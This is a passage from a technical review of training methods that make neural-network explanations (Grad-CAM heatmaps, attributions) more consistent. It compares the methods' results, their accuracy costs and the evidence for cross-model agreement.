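Similar classes are a harder case. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) gives the example of a grid with two dogs of different breeds. The network classified each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid the features of one dog raised the score for the other's breed. A faithful heatmap therefore has to highlight both dogs. Pillai and Pirsiavash could accept this, since they want to change the network and not the heatmap. However, features that many breeds share help a network tell dogs from everything else, and penalizing them may be one reason Pillai and Pirsiavash's networks lost some accuracy.

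### Element-wise Grad-CAM and max pooling

Pillai and Pirsiavash argue that Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradient over each channel throws away information about location, so they leave out the average and multiply gradient and activation position by position:

$$\mathrm{gcam}^t_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \frac{\partial y^t}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $y^t$ is the network's score for class $t$. For example, a single channel might have an activation of 4 in each of two cells, with gradients of 1 in the left cell and −0.5 in the right. Standard Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.25 and gives both cells a score of 1, even though the right cell lowered the class score. The element-wise version gives the left cell 4 and the right cell −2, then replaces the negative score with 0, which leaves the right cell out of the heatmap.

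Draelos and Carin (2020) use the same product in their explanation method, HiResCAM, described in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They prove that HiResCAM is faithful for any network whose last convolutional layer feeds into a single fully connected layer, because the products are then exactly the terms the network adds up to get the class score. This guarantee does not extend to networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as the older AlexNet.

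For an ordinary ResNet, the two versions of Grad-CAM are identical. These networks average each channel over all its positions (global average pooling) before a single fully connected layer computes the scores. The gradient at every position is therefore the channel's weight for the class divided by the number of positions, so averaging it changes nothing. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) had already shown that in such a network the heatmap, before any cut at zero, adds up to the class score. This supports the decision to take Grad-CAM as given, at least for ResNets, since heat on a distractor is a real contribution to the score. The heatmap is a less certain guide to individual pixels, because each position in the last layer combines information from a wide area of the image. A position over the fish may also carry information about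 the hand.

For AlexNet, the measured gain depends on the version of Grad-CAM. Training with the penalty raised the share of heat inside the object's box from 45.78% to 48.10% with standard Grad-CAM, and from 46.79% to 55.20% with the element-wise version. If the loss used the element-wise version, as the paper's equations suggest, most of the gain appears only in the kind of heatmap the network was trained to improve.

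Pillai and Pirsiavash also tried replacing the network's average pooling with global max pooling, because average pooling lets weak evidence from all over the image add up. Global max pooling passes on only the largest activation in each channel, so the gradient is zero everywhere else in that channel, and the element-wise heatmap shrinks to the few positions that determined the score.

Researchers who want to locate whole objects usually prefer average pooling. Zhou and colleagues reason that it rewards a network for finding every distinctive part of an object, whereas max pooling rewards it for finding one. In their tests with the GoogLeNet network, localisation error was 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling, and classification accuracy was similar. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) hypothesises that average pooling also produces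 heat on nearby or correlated background. Pillai and Pirsiavash do not need to locate the whole object, so a small heatmap on the dog's head suits them better than a large one that includes the grass.

### Four measures of a heatmap

Pillai and Pirsiavash evaluated the networks with one existing measure and three new ones. The measures compare each heatmap with a box or outline that people drew around the object. Training does not use these annotations.

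- The pointing game is the share of heatmaps whose hottest point lies on the object, with a tolerance of 15 pixels around it.
- The stochastic pointing game draws 100 points from each heatmap, with hotter positions more likely, and reports the share that land on the object with the same tolerance.
- Content Heatmap is the share of the heat strictly inside the box or outline.
- Negative Quadrants Heatmap is the share of the heat on the distractors when the original image is part of a composite. Lower is better.

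The pointing game is lenient, because a heatmap with its hottest point on the fish passes even if most of the heat is elsewhere. Content Heatmap counts all the heat, but it also credits heat on anything else inside the fish's box. A hand holding the fish by the belly is inside the box, so heat on the hand counts as heat on the fish.

The reference level for heat on distractors is 75%, the share that falls on the three distractors when a heatmap is spread evenly over the composite. However, this measure favours networks trained with the penalty, because they were trained on composites and ordinary networks were not. Pillai and colleagues later described the composites as out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike those a classifier normally receives. Heat inside the box is measured on ordinary photographs, so it is the better test of whether the training carries over to normal use.

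Other researchers use similar grids for different purposes. Rao and colleagues keep the network fixed and use the share of heat in the correct cell to compare explanation methods. *DCBM* (2024) applies Grad-CAM to 2×2 grids to check whether the visual concepts in an explanation belong to the image it explains. A poor score can therefore indicate a fault in the network in one paper and in the explanation method in another. Rao and colleagues separate these cases by processing the four images separately, so that a distractor cannot affect the class score and any heat on it is the explanation method's error.

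### Results on ImageNet

The table gives the results, in percent, for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. "Penalty" means training with the composite images, and "max" means max pooling replaces average pooling.

| Network | Accuracy | Pointing game | Stochastic pointing game | Heat in box | Heat on distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.51 | 72.80 | 53.45 | 45.78 | 43.53 |
| AlexNet, penalty | 56.16 | 73.70 | 61.15 | 48.10 | 33.94 |
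| ResNet18 | 69.43 | 79.80 | 60.50 | 54.36 | 24.35 |
| ResNet18, penalty | 67.74 | 80.00 | 65.85 | 57.73 | 7.62 |
| ResNet18, max | 69.08 | 79.30 | 66.66 | 62.89 | 38.96 |
| ResNet18, max and penalty | 69.02 | 79.60 | 68.74 | 65.35 | 31.15 |
| ResNet50 | 76.13 | 80.00 | 60.95 | 54.78 | 21.48 |
| ResNet50, penalty | 74.40 | 80.30 | 65.26 | 59.42 | 7.43 |
| ResNet50, max | 74.63 | 79.80 | 66.29 | 54.23 | 33.91 |
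| ResNet50, max and penalty | 74.14 | 79.60 | 69.51 | 59.70 | 21.30 |

For ResNet18, the penalty cut heat on distractors by more than two thirds but raised heat inside the box by only 3.4 percentage points. This difference is to be expected, because the loss penalizes heat on the distractors directly and heat on the original image's background only indirectly.

The penalty lowered accuracy by 1.69 percentage points for ResNet18 and 1.73 for ResNet50. Pillai and Pirsiavash call this drop marginal, but for ResNet18 it amounts to about 845 more mistakes on the validation images. The drop also matters when comparing equally accurate models. With an absolute tolerance of one percentage point, a Rashomon set whose best model was the ordinary ResNet18 would exclude the ResNet18 trained with the penalty.

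On ResNet18, max pooling put more heat inside the box than the penalty did, with almost no loss of accuracy, but it also raised heat on distractors from 24.35% to 38.96%. This is probably because a max-pooled channel keeps only its strongest response in the whole composite. If a distractor triggers a stronger response than the original image, the original's contribution to that channel disappears, whereas an average would have kept both. Adding the penalty to max pooling lowered heat on distractors to 31.15%, still higher than for the ordinary network. The combination suits a developer who wants the most heat in the box, but the penalty alone is better for keeping heat off unrelated objects.

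On ResNet50, max pooling alone did not increase the heat in the box, but the stochastic pointing game score rose by more than five points. Apart from random sampling, the two measures differ only in the pointing game's 15-pixel tolerance, so the gap between them is the share of heat outside the box but within 15 pixels of it. That share grew from about 6% to 12%, which means max pooling moved heat closer to the object but not onto it.

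The pointing game scores change by a few tenths of a point for the ResNets, and readers can't tell from the paper whether these changes exceed the normal variation between training runs. The paper reports a spread only for the stochastic pointing game, over five runs. That spread is 0.02 points or less, so it almost certainly comes from redrawing the 100 points, not from retraining the network.

*Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, which introduces a later training method called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, reports a test of the 2021 networks on another kind of transformation: scaling, cropping and flipping images. The test measured how closely each heatmap matched its own transformed version, compared with the heatmaps of 31 other images. Lower scores are better, and a heatmap no closer to that version than to the others would score about 3.47. The ordinary ResNet50 scored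 3.15 and the one trained on composites 3.09, so learning to ignore distractors had hardly made the heatmaps more consistent under these transformations.

Max pooling also made ResNet50 somewhat more resistant to attacks that slightly alter an image's pixels to cause a mistake. Under the weakest attack tested, accuracy was 3.11% for the ordinary network, 6.27% with max pooling, and 8.08% with max pooling and the penalty. Pillai and Pirsiavash's explanation is that max pooling prevents the attacker from adding up faint false evidence over the whole image. The improvement is of little practical use, since the best of the three networks still misclassified more than nine images in ten.

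None of these tests used photographs in which the usual context was missing, such as fish without hands, so they do not establish that the networks had become more reliable. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) studied this question in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, using networks trained to ignore everything outside an expert's mask. Their artificial images contained one or two crosses for the network to count, plus a marker whose position gave away the answer in training but pointed to the wrong answer in testing. On these images, networks with better heatmaps also gave better answers. On medical scans, similar training helped the networks cope with a change in the data, but how well the heatmaps matched the mask was not strongly linked to how well the networks performed. Heatmaps were also a poor guide to the performance of networks trained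 on artificial images with scrambled backgrounds, which learned to count the crosses correctly even though their heatmaps still highlighted the marker.

### Results on MS-COCO and with other explanation methods

To check whether the improvement was specific to Grad-CAM, Pillai and Pirsiavash also applied two other explanation methods to the networks trained on MS-COCO. Contrastive Marginal Winning Probability (cMWP) passes the class score back through the network along connections with positive weights. FullGrad combines the gradient at the input with contributions from individual neurons. The table gives the results for ResNet18 in percent. It uses the F1 score instead of accuracy because each picture has several labels. The F1 score combines the share of predicted objects that are present with the share of present objects that the network finds.

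| ResNet18 version | F1 score | Grad-CAM: in box / on distractors | cMWP: in box / on distractors | FullGrad: in box / on distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.56 | 29.15 / 29.27 | 32.23 / 74.89 | 13.38 / 73.83 |
| Penalty | 68.59 | 29.95 / 28.35 | 34.44 / 74.90 | 13.71 / 73.46 |
| Max | 68.41 | 33.97 / 41.09 | 37.54 / 75.21 | 19.14 / 68.64 |
| Max and penalty | 68.93 | 35.16 / 40.17 | 38.17 / 74.86 | 19.14 / 68.49 |

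The network trained with the penalty had an F1 score about one point higher than the ordinary network's, an improvement Pillai and Pirsiavash had not aimed for. The cause is uncertain because they started this network from one they had already trained on ImageNet with the penalty, so it may differ from the ordinary network in its starting point as well as its loss.

Pillai and Pirsiavash claim in their abstract that the benefits carry over to other explanation methods "on all the evaluation metrics". With the penalty alone, the pointing game score rose from 63.3% to 65.6% under cMWP and from 59.9% to 64.9% under FullGrad. But the share of heat on distractors stayed at 75% under cMWP, the level of an evenly spread heatmap, and was only slightly lower under FullGrad until max pooling reduced it to 68.6%. Heatmaps that hardly distinguish the original image from the distractors cannot provide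 much evidence that the network has learned to ignore the distractors.

The other methods don't fully explain this result, though, because even under Grad-CAM, heat on distractors fell by less than one point on MS-COCO, compared with nearly 17 on ImageNet. One obvious difference is the weight of the penalty, $\lambda$, which was 1 on MS-COCO and 25 on ImageNet. When 29% of the heat is on distractors, the penalty is at least 0.59 with $\lambda = 1$ and at least 14.6 with $\lambda = 25$. The network had started from weights trained with the stronger penalty, so the move to MS-COCO seems to have erased most of what it had learned about ignoring distractors.

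A comparison on ImageNet avoids this problem. Pillai and colleagues report that training ResNet50 with the penalty raised the share of heat inside the box by 4.6 percentage points under Grad-CAM, but only from 74.78% to 75.08% under cMWP. About a fifteenth of the improvement therefore carried over to the other explanation method.

### Consistency within one network and between networks

"Consistent" in the title of the 2021 paper refers to transformation consistency. Pillai and Pirsiavash compare a network's heatmap of an image with the same network's heatmap of a composite that contains the image. They do not compare networks trained from different seeds, so their results do not directly measure cross-model consistency, and any claim that their method makes heatmaps agree across retrained models is a conjecture.

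Training with the penalty might make different networks' heatmaps more alike. One of two equally accurate networks may recognise a dog by its head and the grass, and the other by its head and the lead. If the penalty makes grass and leads less useful, both networks may end up relying on the head alone. If each heatmap had half its heat on the head before this training, the heat they share would rise from 50% to 100%.

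Training could also make two networks' heatmaps less alike. Suppose one network has 40% of its heat on the head, 20% on the paws and 40% on the grass, while another has 20% on the head, 40% on the paws and 40% on the grass. They share 80% of their heat. If training removes the heat on the grass and leaves the other proportions unchanged, one network has two thirds of its heat on the head and one third on the paws, and the other has the reverse. The shared heat falls to 67% because the heatmaps no longer overlap on the grass. The penalty doesn't reduce the difference on the head and paws, because each network's target is its own heatmap. Max pooling could increase the difference by concentrating each heatmap on a few positions.

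Researchers could settle the matter by training ten ResNet18 networks with the ordinary loss and ten with the penalty, varying only the random seed, and then training another twenty the same way with max pooling. They would take validation images that all forty networks classify correctly and calculate the rank correlation between the heatmaps of every pair of networks within each group of ten. Pillai and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet50 takes about 70 hours to train on two graphics cards, so training forty of the smaller networks would take a lot of computing time but would be feasible.

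The comparison would need several controls. To discount heatmaps that always cover the middle of the picture, the researchers should subtract the correlation between heatmaps of different images. Because the penalty lowers accuracy, they should also include ordinary networks whose training they stopped early to match it. Since agreement may depend on the explanation method, they should repeat the measurement with a method that the loss did not use, such as RISE. Finally, they should measure agreement inside and outside the object's box separately. If the networks agree because the penalty limits their use of context, it should mainly remove disagreements about the background, and two networks that rely on different parts of the dog should still do so.

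## Later training methods and their cost in accuracy

Pillai and Pirsiavash's method requires class labels and trains the network on composite images unlike any it will process in use. Later methods also add a penalty on explanations to the training objective, but differ in what they compare. Most still compare explanations within one network, though a few try to make separate networks' explanations agree, which is closer to what the applicant with two letters needs.

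### Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency

Pillai and colleagues replaced the composites with the scaling, cropping and flipping that developers already apply to training images. If someone flips a photograph of a dog, the dog's heatmap should flip with it. Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency therefore makes two heatmaps for each image $x_i$. It transforms the image's ordinary heatmap to get $T_i(g_i(x_i))$, and it computes a new heatmap from the transformed image to get $g_i(T_i(x_i))$. The loss is small if these two match and the heatmaps of the other images in the batch look different:

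$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\, g_i(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\, g_j(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for two heatmaps with no heat in common to 1 for two with the same pattern. The constant $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter, and Pillai and colleagues set it to 0.5. Suppose that in a batch of four images, one image's two heatmaps have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the other three images' heatmaps have a similarity of 0.8 to that image's. The loss is 1.24. If the three similarities of 0.8 drop to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.85, although the image's own pair has not changed.

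The loss doesn't require labels because Grad-CAM explains whatever class the network predicts for the original image, and the method uses the same class for the transformed copy. It also doesn't require composites, since the flip or crop has a known effect on the heatmap.

The loss compares each image with the others. Without the comparison, a network could satisfy the loss by spreading heat evenly over every picture, because an even heatmap looks the same after any flip or crop. When Pillai and colleagues left out the other images, the share of heat inside the object's box on ResNet50 fell to 39.84%, below the ordinary network's 54.77%. However, the comparison also penalises similarity between heatmaps that ought to be similar, such as those for two photographs of birds in the centre of the frame.

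With the full loss, ResNet50's heat inside the box rose to 71.75%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.13% to 74.60%. Training took about 100 hours instead of 70. The new network scored 2.64 on the test of scaled, cropped and flipped images, compared with 3.15 for the ordinary network. The best possible score with these settings is about 1.65, so the training closed roughly a third of the gap.

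The insertion score, which measures faithfulness by restoring pixels in order of their heat, rose from 0.486 to 0.522. The network has also changed, so the higher score might also mean that the network can recognise objects from fewer pixels. The improvement was mostly confined to Grad-CAM, under which the share of heat inside the box rose by 17 points, compared with 0.7 under cMWP.

Pillai and colleagues also tested the network on UnRel, which contains photographs of unusual combinations, such as a person riding a giraffe. On the 28 kinds of object that UnRel shares with ImageNet, their training method raised the share of heat inside the box from 51.66% to 74.20% but lowered accuracy from 40.66% to 38.25%. If the ordinary network had been failing because it relied on familiar surroundings, moving its heat onto the object should have improved accuracy.

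Accuracy did not fall smoothly as the penalty's weight $\lambda$ increased. On ResNet18, a weight of only 0.01 reduced accuracy from 69.76% to 66.97% and raised heat inside the box by less than two points. At the chosen weight of 1, accuracy was 66.37% and heat inside the box was 65.83%. A weight of 2 put less heat inside the box than no penalty did. The drop of almost three points in accuracy at a weight of 0.01 is surprisingly large, so some of it may come from another difference between the training runs.

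The results were better on small datasets whose classes look alike. Accuracy rose from 80.09% to 81.49% for 200 bird species and from 83.65% to 85.72% for aircraft types, with smaller gains for cars and flowers. With only five training images per species, bird accuracy rose from 51.7% to 55.2%.

### Consistent evidence under flips and rotations

A consistent heatmap is only useful if it reports what the network relies on. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, argue that Grad-CAM and similar methods are not faithful enough to train on, because a network can learn to produce matching heatmaps while its decisions still depend on different evidence. They fine-tuned vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, with an explanation method called LIMA that tests regions of the image directly:

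1. Divide the image into 16 regions. Add regions one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves a score. The score is high when the selected regions are enough for the network to predict the class and the remaining regions are not.
2. Stop when the network's output for the class, given only the selected regions, reaches 0.7.
3. Flip the image, and flip the ordered list of regions in the same way.
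4. Penalise the network if the search on the flipped image would choose regions in a different order, or if the complete list no longer brings the output to 0.7.

The search makes discrete choices, which gradient descent cannot adjust directly, so the loss uses the scores behind those choices. Let $q_i(r)$ be the score after adding region $r$ at step $i$, $r_i^*$ the region that should come next, $C_i$ the other regions still available, and $\delta$ a safety margin. The ranking part of the loss is

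$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{r \in C_i} \max\big(0,\; q_i(r) - q_i(r_i^*) + \delta\big)}{\sum_i |C_i|}$$

If the margin is 0.1, the correct region scores 0.50 and its rivals score 0.45 and 0.30, the penalties are 0.05 and 0, which average 0.025. The other part, $\max(0,\, 0.7 - p + \delta)$, penalises the network if its output $p$ for the complete list is below $0.7 + \delta$. Jiao and colleagues apply both parts only when the network is correct and confident and the selected regions are small. Otherwise, they use only the ordinary classification loss for that image.

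On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the stability of the ViT-B/16 network rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while its accuracy fell from 93.60% to 93.32%. Its insertion score rose from 0.450 to 0.684, and its deletion score, for which lower is better, fell from 0.136 to 0.052. A larger transformer's stability rose from 0.15 to 0.23, and its accuracy also fell by about 0.3 points.

The stability score depends on the size of the explanations as well as their overlap, so a doubled score does not mean that the regions overlap twice as much. The score divides the area that the original and flipped explanations share by the area they cover together. If they cover more than two thirds of the image together, the score is also multiplied by the share of the image left uncovered. For example, if each explanation covers 55% of the image and together they cover 70%, their overlap is 0.57 but the score is only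 0.17. If each covers 31% with the same relative overlap, the score stays at 0.57. Training reduced the average area from 55% to 31%, so some of the gain may come from smaller explanations. LIMA, the method the network was trained on, also produced all of these scores. Under Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method, the share of heat on the object rose only from 74.0% to 75.0%.

Accuracy tests provide better evidence that the network changed because they do not depend on the explanation method. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual poses and settings, accuracy rose from 36.1% to 40.9%, compared with 36.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Jiao and colleagues also adapted the two earlier methods to this transformer. The composite penalty reached 38.8% and the contrastive loss 39.1%, so penalties on gradient-based heatmaps also helped here, unlike on UnRel. On the full ImageNet validation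 set, all three methods scored between 82.50% and 82.58%, compared with 82.15% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the 100-class version, the two earlier methods lowered accuracy by one point or more and did not improve stability.

### Consensus between explanation methods

The contrastive loss and the region search both improved the explanation method they trained on much more than the other methods tested. This matters in practice, because 84% of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had met disagreements between explanation methods in their daily work. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, respond by training a network until two methods agree about it:

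$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\big[\mu\, s(E_1,E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1,E_2)\big]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two attributions for the same prediction. The term $s$ is their rank correlation, and $p$ is their Pearson correlation, which compares the raw scores and so includes the signs that rank correlation ignores. Schwarzschild and colleagues mostly used $\mu = 0.75$, and they used a smooth approximation of the ranks to allow gradient descent. Their published equation adds the correlations instead of subtracting them, which is presumably a misprint because it would train the model to make the two attributions disagree.

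They applied the loss to small neural networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each, using the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients as the two methods. On California Housing, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the share of feature pairs that both methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the loss did not use, also rose from 56% to 79%. The table gives test accuracy in percent as the weight on agreement increases.

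| Dataset | Linear model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues accept a loss of accuracy as long as the network still beats a linear model, because otherwise the linear model would be the better choice. On California Housing, the network kept only 28% of its advantage over the linear model at $\lambda = 0.75$. With Pearson correlation alone and $\lambda = 0.5$, it scored 80.3%, which is worse than the linear model.

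The loss also makes the network behave more like a linear model. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the output between the baseline and the input, while the plain gradient is the slope at the input. The two are equal everywhere only if the output is linear, so the network can reduce the loss by making its output more linear. Schwarzschild and colleagues fitted linear functions to the network's output on flat slices through the data, and the error of the fit fell as $\lambda$ increased. But weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made networks similarly linear and hardly improved agreement, so linearity alone does not explain why the loss improves agreement.

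They also checked whether the methods agreed only because their explanations had become meaningless. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often a random feature reached the top five. This rate did not generally increase, although it rose from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP on California Housing.

Explanation methods can agree on each model and still give different explanations for different models. The two credit models that used different measures of card debt are both linear, so for each one the slope at the input equals the average slope along the path. This loss would therefore have nothing to correct, yet the explanations attribute one model's output to the first measure and the other's to the second.

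#### Flatter networks and larger losses

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give a mathematical reason to prefer straighter functions. For a one-layer model $f(x) = H(\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $w$ is the vector of weights and $H$ a smooth function, they prove that

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

The gradient therefore changes little between similar inputs if the weights and the curvature of $H$ are small. In a linear model, the curvature is zero and the gradient is the same for every input. For deep networks, Bhusal and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. They also added a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps.

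Their networks' explanations were sparser and more stable when the input contained noise, but accuracy fell substantially. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, it fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% when the blurring layer was added. On the other two datasets it fell by about ten points. Much of this loss comes from making the networks resistant to attacks, which usually lowers accuracy, rather than from making their explanations stable. Still, 65 people in a study rated the explanations from the networks with the blurring layer as more trustworthy, although those networks made more mistakes than ordinary ones on all three datasets.

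### Training separate networks to agree

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) directly measured agreement between retrained models. They trained text classifiers ten times with different seeds and found that, on average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between runs. They mainly examined attention, the weights a network gives words when it combines them, and also tested gradients and LIME.

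Their remedy is to average a network's weights during training. After each update, the average $\bar{W}$ moves slightly towards the current weights $W$:

$$\bar{W} \leftarrow \bar{W} + \frac{W - \bar{W}}{t+1}$$

where $t$ counts the updates so far. At the end of each pass through the data, the average replaces the network's weights, and training continues from there. Earlier weight averaging usually started only when training was at least three quarters complete. A variant updates the average only after unusually large changes in the weights. The random order of the training data moves the weights back and forth, and averaging cancels some of that movement. It cannot directly remove the effect of different starting weights, because each run averages only its own history.

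Averaging reduced the spread in accuracy between seeds by a mean of 72%. In one example, it also reduced the difference between the runs' attention by about 60%. For convolutional networks, mean accuracy rose on four of the six two-class datasets. The largest drop was from 87.4% to 85.9%, on a dataset of diabetes patients' medical records, but averaging also reduced the variation in accuracy between seeds there from 2.3 points to about 0.3.

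The 60% figure needs some caution because it uses relative entropy, which falls when attention becomes more even. If one network gives two words weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the relative entropy is 1.76. If the weights become 0.6 and 0.4 in the first network and 0.4 and 0.6 in the second, it drops to 0.08, even though the networks still rank the words in opposite orders. Madhyastha and Jain also compared the sets of top words, and these became more alike too, so more even attention is probably not the whole explanation.

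#### Distillation that keeps the teacher's explanations

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher, usually a larger network. A student can match its teacher's accuracy without relying on the same features. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, therefore add a term that compares their explanations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} + \lambda\Big(1 - \mathrm{sim}\big(E(T,x,\hat{y}_T),\, E(S,x,\hat{y}_T)\big)\Big)$$

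The first term is the ordinary distillation loss. $E(T,x,\hat{y}_T)$ and $E(S,x,\hat{y}_T)$ are the teacher's and student's heatmaps for the class the teacher predicts, and sim is again cosine similarity. The loss does not compare the networks' internal layers, so the teacher and student can have different architectures.

With 50 ImageNet images per class, the added term raised a ResNet18 student's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9%. The share of images on which the student predicted the same class as its ResNet34 teacher rose from 55.5% to 61.7%. With all of ImageNet, accuracy stayed at 71.8% and agreement rose by 0.4 points. To compare explanations rather than predictions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a teacher they had previously trained to keep its heat inside the object's box. The teacher had 75.7% of its heat there, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary student and 71.1% for a student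 trained with the added term. This is indirect evidence that the explanations agree, since two heatmaps can both lie inside the box and highlight different parts of the object.

The method can also pass on transformation consistency. An ordinary vision transformer divides an image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, so its explanations change when the image shifts by a few pixels. When a transformer learned from a convolutional teacher, its explanations responded to shifts much as the teacher's did, and its accuracy rose from 64.8% to 66.3%.

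A lender could use distillation to keep its letters consistent by training April's model as the student of March's. Two students of the same teacher should also resemble each other. However, distillation copies whatever the teacher's random seed contributed to its explanations, and it can copy shortcuts too. A test with birds on misleading backgrounds shows that the benefit depends on the teacher. The teacher had been trained to rely on the bird, and the explanation term raised the accuracy of four kinds of student from 20–28% to 32–38%. Guessing would have achieved 50%, so those students still relied heavily on the background.

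Other researchers have varied what the student learns from. In *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation*, Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues (2023) used a teacher that explains groups of features and found that its students could substantially outperform ordinary ones. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), the training data include the reasons for the labels. Ten models trained this way agreed on their predictions even when the dataset was small, while models trained on labels alone needed much more data to agree. The researchers infer that the models most probably used the same reasons, but similar predictions do not establish that.

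Ordinary distillation is not a reliable substitute. In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) trained ResNet34 students to match only the predictions of a ResNet152 teacher. In some settings, the students' coarse Grad-CAM heatmaps covered the objects slightly better than before distillation. In all five settings, however, the detailed, pixel-level heatmaps had a smaller share of their heat on the objects. Developers who check only the coarse heatmaps could miss this change.

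Another approach is to keep the training loss unchanged and look for features whose importance is stable. *RoSHAP* (2026) refits a model on resampled data and ranks features higher if their SHAP scores are both large and stable. Models restricted to the top features performed about as well as models using all the features, with far fewer inputs. However, if a dataset has two interchangeable measures of debt, importance may shift from one to the other between fits. Both would then look unstable, and the ranking could demote them even though the model needs one of them.

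For most of the methods in this section, nobody has measured whether retrained networks agree more. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a score that could help, based on how much an input's attribution changes on average from one trained version to the next. The score suits versions with a natural order, such as a lender's monthly updates. Models that differ only in their seed have no such order, and with ten of them the score would use only nine of the 45 possible pairs.

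### When the penalty helps and when it removes useful evidence

An explanation penalty restricts which networks training can produce. When there are few training examples, many networks fit them, and the penalty can help select one that works on new images. The labels in a large training set already narrow the choice, so the penalty may exclude the most accurate network. The results mostly fit this account. The contrastive loss raised accuracy by 3.5 points with five images per bird species but lowered it by 1.5 on ImageNet. Explanation-enhanced distillation raised accuracy by 5.1 points with 50 images per class but made no improvement with the full dataset. *Semi-supervised Image Classification with Grad-CAM Consistency* (Lee and Cho, 2021) also reports gains with 5,000 labelled images, from 89.6% to at most 91.0%, but the variation between runs was nearly as large.

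Besides the amount of data, accuracy can depend on whether the penalty removes evidence that the network needs. Pillai and colleagues show a photograph of a dogsled for which the ordinary network highlights the sled and the network trained with their loss highlights the dog. ImageNet has many classes of dog, so the sled distinguishes this picture from the others. One photograph cannot show how often this happens, but developers could look for it by comparing accuracy class by class. If accuracy falls mainly in classes that depend on several objects, the penalty is probably removing useful evidence. Developers could also measure accuracy on objects in unusual settings, which should rise if the network has stopped relying on misleading context.

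Jiao and colleagues may have lost less accuracy partly because they applied the penalty only to confident, correct predictions with compact explanations, but starting from trained networks may also have helped. The table compares the methods. Accuracy changes are in percentage points relative to ordinary training, or to ordinary distillation in the last row.

| Method | What training makes agree | Cross-model consistency measured? | Change in accuracy |
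|---|---|---|---|
| Composite images (Pillai and Pirsiavash) | Heatmaps of an image alone and in a composite | No | −1.7 on ImageNet (ResNet50) |
| Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (Pillai and colleagues) | Heatmaps of an image and its transformed copy | No | −1.5 on ImageNet (ResNet50); +0.1 to +2.1 on four fine-grained datasets |
| Region search (Jiao and colleagues) | Order of important regions before and after a flip | No | −0.3 on 100 ImageNet classes; +0.4 on full ImageNet (ViT-B/16) |
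| Consensus training (Schwarzschild and colleagues) | Two explanation methods on one network | No | −0.1 to −1.7 at λ = 0.5 |
| Adversarial training with blurring (Bhusal and colleagues) | Predictions for an image and slightly altered copies | No | −9.6 to −29.7 |
| Weight averaging (Madhyastha and Jain) | Nothing directly; it averages the weights within each run | Yes, across 10 seeds, and 100 on some datasets | −1.5 to +1.3 (convolutional networks) |
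| Explanation-enhanced distillation (Parchami-Araghi and colleagues) | Heatmaps of a student and its teacher | Indirectly, by the location of the heat | 0.0 on full ImageNet; +5.1 with 50 images per class |

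## The case for explaining each model as it is

The training methods above change a network so that its explanations match other explanations, such as the heatmap for a flipped image or from a teacher network. Another response is to accept the disagreement. On this view, an explanation is an account of why one particular model gave a particular output. If the March and April models rely on different inputs, their correct explanations differ, and a method that made them match would be wrong about at least one of the models.

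Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations. One of their seven criteria is consistency, which they define as getting the same explanation every time the method runs on the same model and input. Some earlier definitions also require agreement between models trained on the same data, but Dembinsky and colleagues leave this out. They treat the model as part of what an explanation explains, so explaining a different model is a separate task. They reject the assumption that "different models should all follow the same reasoning", and cite work by Anders and colleagues in which two models with the same outward behaviour had radically different inner workings.

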